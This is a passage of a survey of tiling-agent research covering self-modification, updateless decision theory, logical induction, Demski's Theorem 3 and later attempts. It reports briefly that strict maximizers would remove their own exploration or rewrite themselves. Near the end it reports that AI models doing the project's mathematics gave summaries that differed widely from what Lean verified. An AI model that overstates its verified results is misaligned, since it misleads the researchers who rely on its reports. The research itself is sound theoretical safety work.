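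Without exploration, however, the agent's conditional expectations may be nonsense. In the cosmic ray problem, an agent slightly prefers the left of two paths and always takes it. It believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, so when it conditions on going right, it also conditions on being damaged. It therefore expects the right-hand path to end badly and never finds out otherwise. This also violates the fairness assumption, even though nothing about the environment is unfair.

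Exploring less and less often doesn't remove the conflict. According to Diffractor, the useful theorems about conditional expectations apply only if the action's probabilities on successive days add up to infinity. An agent that tries an action with probability 1/t on day t meets this condition. It can expect about 7.5 trials by day 1,000, and that number grows without limit. With probability 1/t², it can expect fewer than two trials ever. But even on the 1/t schedule, the agent loses on average about a thousandth of what is at stake on day 1,000 by exploring, and a strict maximizer will replace itself to avoid that loss.

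### Two cases left open

Diffractor did not know how the agent would behave in the procrastination paradox, in which it should put off pressing a button for as long as possible but must press it eventually. Suppose that pressing on day t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t and never pressing gives 0. An agent that trusts itself to press the button tomorrow will always estimate that waiting another day is better. If it reasons this way every day, it never presses the button and gets 0. Eisenstat's theorem excludes this case by requiring the utility function U to be continuous. U is discontinuous here because the utility approaches 1 as the agent presses later and later, but is 0 if it never presses. The August argument doesn't include that requirement. Without it, an agent might tile perfectly and pass the same mistake on to every successor.

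The other case is Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver will rescue a traveller stranded in the desert only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay on reaching town. Once in town, the traveller has nothing to gain by paying. In such cases, a later action affects the chance of an earlier observation. Diffractor wanted the theorem to cover them, but the policies in this argument take no observations as input.

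### The nine obstacles again

Diffractor judged how well the new argument handled each obstacle on the June list. Some of these judgments seem generous. For example, looking one step ahead avoids multiplying many small probabilities together, but a single action can still be too improbable to condition on safely.

| Obstacle from June 2018 | Diffractor's verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A formula for U leads to CDT | Solved | The agent conditions on its own action, which makes it an EDT agent |
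| 2. Conditioning on long sequences is unstable | Solved | The agent looks one step ahead and copies a good plan one move at a time |
| 3. The agent loses track of itself after a rewrite | Solved in June | The chain of successors defines the past |
| 4. The later self forgets | Not solved directly | Conditional trust probably fails, though the proof needs no explicit list of past actions |
| 5. The agent must simulate its rivals | Partly solved | Only tomorrow's self needs to know the rival's move |
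| 6. The environment punishes one kind of agent | Not fixable | The fairness assumption excludes it |
| 7. No feedback on rewrites | Partly solved | Only actions affect utility, and an action is more probable than a particular rewrite |
| 8. The agent must predict its own choice | Dodged | Diffractor treats this as much the same as obstacle 5 |
| 9. Errors add up over long horizons | Not addressed | The proof assumes exact equalities, though looking only one step ahead may help |

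## Updateless agents and the return to logical induction (2024 to 2026)

By late 2024, Abram Demski knew of nobody else still working on tiling. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), he invited people to join a project on tiling theorems for updateless agents. The post credits "Sam" with "a limited tiling result" for agents that decide by logical induction, presumably Eisenstat's theorem of June 2018. Demski hoped to improve on it considerably.

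In a comment below the post, Demski gave reasons for abandoning proof-based agents: the ways around the Löbian obstacle look suspicious, results about probabilities seem strong enough without them, and maximizing expected value describes an agent better than searching for a proof that each action is safe. Demski would rather prove that the system as a whole has some safety property, and then check what happens when the assumptions are not exactly true.

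Researchers at MIRI had already found one way for probabilistic agents to reason about agents like themselves, using a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that can report the output of any computation, including the agents' own. An agent with the oracle can easily trust its successor because it can look up what the successor will do, but looking this up violates the Vingean principle. Demski therefore returned to logical induction, which doesn't give agents this foresight.

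The main result of this period is a theorem in *Understanding Trust*, whose text dates from March 2025. The theorem shows that an updateless agent has no reason to rewrite itself, but it doesn't yet apply to a logical inductor.

### Choosing as if nothing had been observed

Counterfactual mugging shows why an agent that updates on what it observes may fail to tile. Omega, a perfect predictor, flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the flip, an agent that would pay has an expected gain of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so a CDT or EDT agent refuses. Before the flip, it can predict that it will refuse, so it has a reason to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. A UDT agent already pays, so it has no such reason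 to rewrite itself.

Demski and colleagues prove their main theorem for UDT 1.0, which picks one action at a time. Facing an observation o, it picks the action a that maximizes

E_p(u | π*(o) = a).

Here u is the agent's utility, and π* is its policy, which lists its response to every possible observation. A policy-point is one entry in that list, an observation paired with an action. The condition means "I respond to o with a". The expectation uses the prior p, the agent's probabilities before it observed anything.

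Every choice uses the same p, so the later self can't disagree with the earlier one about what an action is worth. This removes the need for the disputed assumption from August 2018 that an agent trusts its later expectations even when it conditions on its own action.

UDT 1.0 can still fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which it pressed, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If its prior gives an 80 per cent chance that the other choice is red, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green $2. It therefore presses red both times and gets $5 instead of $10. Such an agent would gain by rewriting itself, so a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude these cases. UDT 1.1, which chooses the whole policy in a single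 calculation, coordinates perfectly and tiles if the environment is fair, but only because it leaves no later decisions that the agent would need to trust.

### Theorem 3

The agent now faces o and could take an action m that rewrites its response to another observation, o′. Let E(a, b) be its expected utility if it responds to o with a and to o′ with b, and let E(a) be its expected utility given only that it responds to o with a. The theorem has five assumptions.

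Limited Self-Modification allows m to change exactly one policy-point, by forcing the response to o′ to be some b₀. The response b₀ can't be another rewrite, and m can't change the response to o.

Fine-Grained Fairness is the condition that E(m) = E(m̂, b₀), where m̂ looks like m from the outside but changes nothing. For example, if m is a robot altering its own circuits with a soldering iron, m̂ is the robot pretending to alter them. The agent must value actually altering its circuits the same as pretending to and then responding with b₀ anyway.

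Faith in Joint Argmax concerns the pair of responses with the highest expected utility. It requires the agent to expect at least as much utility from the later response when it is described only as "the later half of the best pair" as when it is specified explicitly.

Action Coordination makes the agent certain that the response to o′ that looks best by itself is also the later half of the best pair. This rules out the button problem, where red looks best by itself but the best pair is green and green.

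Knowledge of Decision Procedure makes the agent certain that it follows the UDT 1.0 rule, although it may not know what the rule will output.

In the proof, a stands for any response to o that rewrites nothing:

1. By fairness, E(m) = E(m̂, b₀).
2. This is at most the highest value of E(a, b₀), because m̂ is one of the available responses a.
3. That is at most the highest value of E(a, b), because b₀ is one of the possible responses b.
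4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, that is at most the highest value of E(a, "the later half of the best pair").
5. By Action Coordination, that equals the highest value of E(a, "whatever looks best at o′ by itself").
6. The agent already knows that it will do whatever looks best at o′, so it can drop the condition. What remains is the highest value of E(a).

The rewrite m therefore never looks strictly better than the best action that rewrites nothing.

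In Theorem 3, the predecessor trusts an equally capable later self without having to work out what that self will do, whereas Eisenstat's theorem covered only rivals that the agent could simulate. But the alternatives in Theorem 3 are very limited, since each rewrite forces one fixed response to one observation. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that could replace its whole decision rule or build a better reasoner.

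Demski and colleagues call these restrictions severe and expect to relax them, though not entirely. An agent that learns from experience can't find out how good a permanent change to itself is, because it never sees all the consequences.

### Valuing a move before finding it

Demski and colleagues' main criticism of their theorem concerns step 4. Suppose a chess program can fix its reply to a certain position before the game begins. It values the game at 0.8 if it will move the bishop in that position and at 0.6 if it will move the knight. It values the game at only 0.7 if it will play "whichever move I rate higher", because it hasn't yet computed which move that is. So it rewrites itself to fix the bishop move, although it would have moved the bishop anyway.

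Faith in Joint Argmax excludes this by requiring the program to value "whichever move I rate higher" at 0.8 or more. Demski and colleagues compare this requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The agent needn't know its future choice, but it must estimate the value of that choice as accurately as if it did, or overestimate it.

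Both 2018 proofs relied on the same problematic assumption, that abstract and concrete actions have equal expected utility. Theorem 3 needs only an inequality, which allows the agent to overrate its future choice. But a logical inductor isn't guaranteed to satisfy even the inequality on a given day.

The proof also relies on expectations about expectations, because the agent reasons about what it will rate highest. A logical inductor can have such beliefs, so Demski and colleagues suggest basing a more realistic result on logical induction.

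### The trouble with an inductor's prior

UDT relies on its prior, but a logical inductor's first prices can be almost anything. An agent that did whatever it would have committed to on day 1 would forever act on nearly arbitrary beliefs.

An updateless agent can choose badly even with a reasonable-looking prior. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes an agent whose prior gives a 50 per cent chance of being in Lizard World, where lizards reward agents whose policy is to update on what they observe. If the reward is worth $1,000, refusing all counterfactual muggings has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000 = $500 under the prior, while paying Omega on Earth has an expected value of only 0.5 × $45 = $22.50. The agent therefore refuses to pay on Earth, even when it can see that there are no lizards.

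Letting the agent use its latest beliefs would bring back the original problem with counterfactual mugging. Demski and colleagues look for a compromise in a version of the mugging where the coin is biased and every bias is equally likely. Omega flips the coin a few times as a demonstration before the flip that counts.

Suppose first that Omega, when the coin lands tails, considers only what the agent would have done after seeing the same demonstration flips. If h is the chance of heads estimated from those flips, paying is worth 100(1 − h) − 10h dollars, which is positive when h < 10/11. The UDT agent therefore pays after 18 heads in 20 demonstration flips, when the estimate is 19/22 (about 0.86), but refuses after 20 heads, when it is 21/22 (about 0.95).

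Suppose instead that Omega considers what the agent would have done after each demonstration it might have seen, and pays the $100 with the overall probability that the agent would have handed over the $10. UDT then hands over the $10 regardless of what the demonstration showed, so it uses the demonstration as evidence exactly when Omega does.

Demski and colleagues want an inductor to treat the results of its own computations the same way. It should act on what it has worked out, unless its choice affects what happens, or how likely it is to happen, in cases where the computation came out differently. A bad prior would then do less harm. They don't know what extra conditions would make an inductor behave this way, partly because it isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking.

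### Belief states too large to price

An agent's beliefs can change even when it sees nothing new, so a list of what it has seen doesn't fully describe its situation. Demski and colleagues propose treating the agent's complete set of beliefs as its observation, so that a policy assigns an action to every possible belief state.

UDT averages over possible observations, so it needs a probability for each one. The inductor can't provide these when the observation is the full list of its prices tomorrow. On any day it has priced only finitely many sentences, and a sentence stating such a list is far longer than any of them, so it has no meaningful price today.

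Eisenstat proposed a modification, Bayesian Logical Induction, to supply them. It starts with an inductor Q whose prices already follow the ordinary rules of probability for "and", "or" and "not". A sentence is small on a given day if Q gives it a real price, and large otherwise. Nobody can exploit the inductor through its prices for large sentences, so Eisenstat is free to reset them. The new inductor, P, has to meet four constraints, where L is a possible price list and L[φ] is the price it gives to a sentence φ:

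1. For a small sentence, P's price is Q's price, slightly rounded so that the number of possible price lists stays finite.
2. If P supposes that Q's price list on some later day is L, it adopts L's prices: P_n(φ | Q_m = L) = L[φ] for any day m after n.
3. If it supposes price lists for several later days, it adopts the prices of the latest one.
4. Today's price is the average of tomorrow's possible prices, weighted by their probabilities: P_n(φ) = Σ P_n(Q_(n+1) = L) · L[φ], with the sum over all possible lists L.

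If φ's price is 0.6 today and tomorrow's list will price it at either 0.8 or 0.5, the list with 0.8 must have probability 1/3 and the list with 0.5 must have probability 2/3. Each day's change in prices is then a Bayesian update on that day's price list, which UDT can treat as its observation. The fourth constraint is an exact version of belief self-trust, which a standard inductor reaches only in the limit.

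The constraints permit a useless solution. P can be certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's, which automatically makes the average in the fourth constraint correct. But when a price changes, P has to update on an event it gave probability zero, which Bayes' rule doesn't cover. P's small beliefs also probably don't predict fixed prices, so they conflict with its large beliefs. Demski and colleagues conclude that Eisenstat's proposal is incomplete.

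UDT also has to estimate what would follow from a policy-point, such as "in belief state L, I take action a", which is also a large sentence. Demski and colleagues conjecture that two further rules would help. One requires the expectation of A + B to equal the sum of the expectations of A and B. The other comes from Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on an earlier inductor-based UDT that produced no tiling theorem. Under Soto's rule, an inductor that believes a universal statement must also believe each instance of it, even when the sentence for that instance is large. It is still a conjecture that these additions are enough for a tiling theorem.

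### Later attempts

Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops the idea that self-modification is a special kind of action. In Theorem 3, a rewrite always works and has known effects, whereas in the newer paper any action might disrupt the agent's computation, with a probability the agent has to estimate. This is more realistic, since an agent can damage itself by accident as well as by editing its code. According to Demski's notes on writing the paper (2025), the idea came from Scott Garrabrant, who suggested letting instances of a UDT agent communicate. That could help in cases like the two buttons, where each instance has to guess what the other will do. Demski regards the paper as an incremental improvement, and in *Coherent Care* (February 2026) he was still trying to settle on an achievable next theorem.

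*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a web paper, tries to adapt Theorem 3 to agents with limited computing time. It is undated but cites a manuscript from September 2025. The site belongs to Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics. He is probably Eduard Kapelko, because the site lists a paper that appears to be Kapelko's *Cyclic Ablation* (2025).

Its first theorem is simple and looks correct. If Faith in Joint Argmax fails by ε and the other assumptions hold exactly, no rewrite looks more than ε better than the best ordinary action, because the later steps of the proof don't magnify the error. For the chess program, which undervalued its own choice by 0.1, fixing a move could look at most 0.1 better than leaving the choice open.

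The paper then considers an agent that faces the same decision repeatedly and keeps testing promises such as "choose this pair of actions and you will get 0.8". The difference between the best available value and what the agent gets goes to zero on average, which is a weaker guarantee than the difference itself going to zero. If the difference is 0.5 on days 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and zero on all other days, it averages only 0.002 over the first thousand days, but the difference on any one of those four days could lead the agent to rewrite itself.

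The paper's attempt to deal with the remaining assumptions has a more serious gap, at the same step where earlier attempts failed. One of its lemmas bounds the agent's errors given some condition, but only if the condition's probability stays above zero in the limit. The proof applies the lemma to every available action, including those the agent never takes, whose probability tends to zero.

In an alternative version that avoids this step, the agent commits to trying every pair of ordinary actions infinitely often, but less and less frequently. This version assumes that each pair's average payoff never changes, and it takes the commitment as given, although a maximizer has a reason to remove its own exploration. The agent still never tries an actual rewrite. It learns the value of pretending to rewrite and then responding with b₀, but the proof doesn't show that it will come to assign the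 same value to the actual rewrite.

Even if someone repaired these gaps, the theorem would cover only rewrites of a single policy-point. It also requires the agent and its successor to share one inductor and judge the decision by the same day's prices. The paper leaves open what happens when the successor has its own inductor, including the most interesting case, where the successor has thought longer than its predecessor and reached different conclusions.

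In 2026, Demski and Anson Berns began working on trust between separate inductors. Demski's *What comes with cheap math?* (2026) describes the project, in which one inductor stands for human scientific and philosophical progress and another for an AI system that improves over time. Demski and Berns want to know when the first can justifiably trust the second. They started from philosophers' work on when to defer to someone else's judgement and translated it into a criterion for inductors. Berns has mostly looked for proposals that fail the criterion, and Demski for ones that meet it.

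AI models, mainly Claude Opus 4.8, did much of the mathematics and checked it in the proof-checking language Lean. Demski was going through the arguments by hand but had not yet read the formal theorem statements. He had several times found large gaps between the claims in a summary and what Lean had verified. The project also sets aside the updateless reasoning of *Understanding Trust*. The project's agents take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so they have the same reason as Eisenstat's agent to give up their design.
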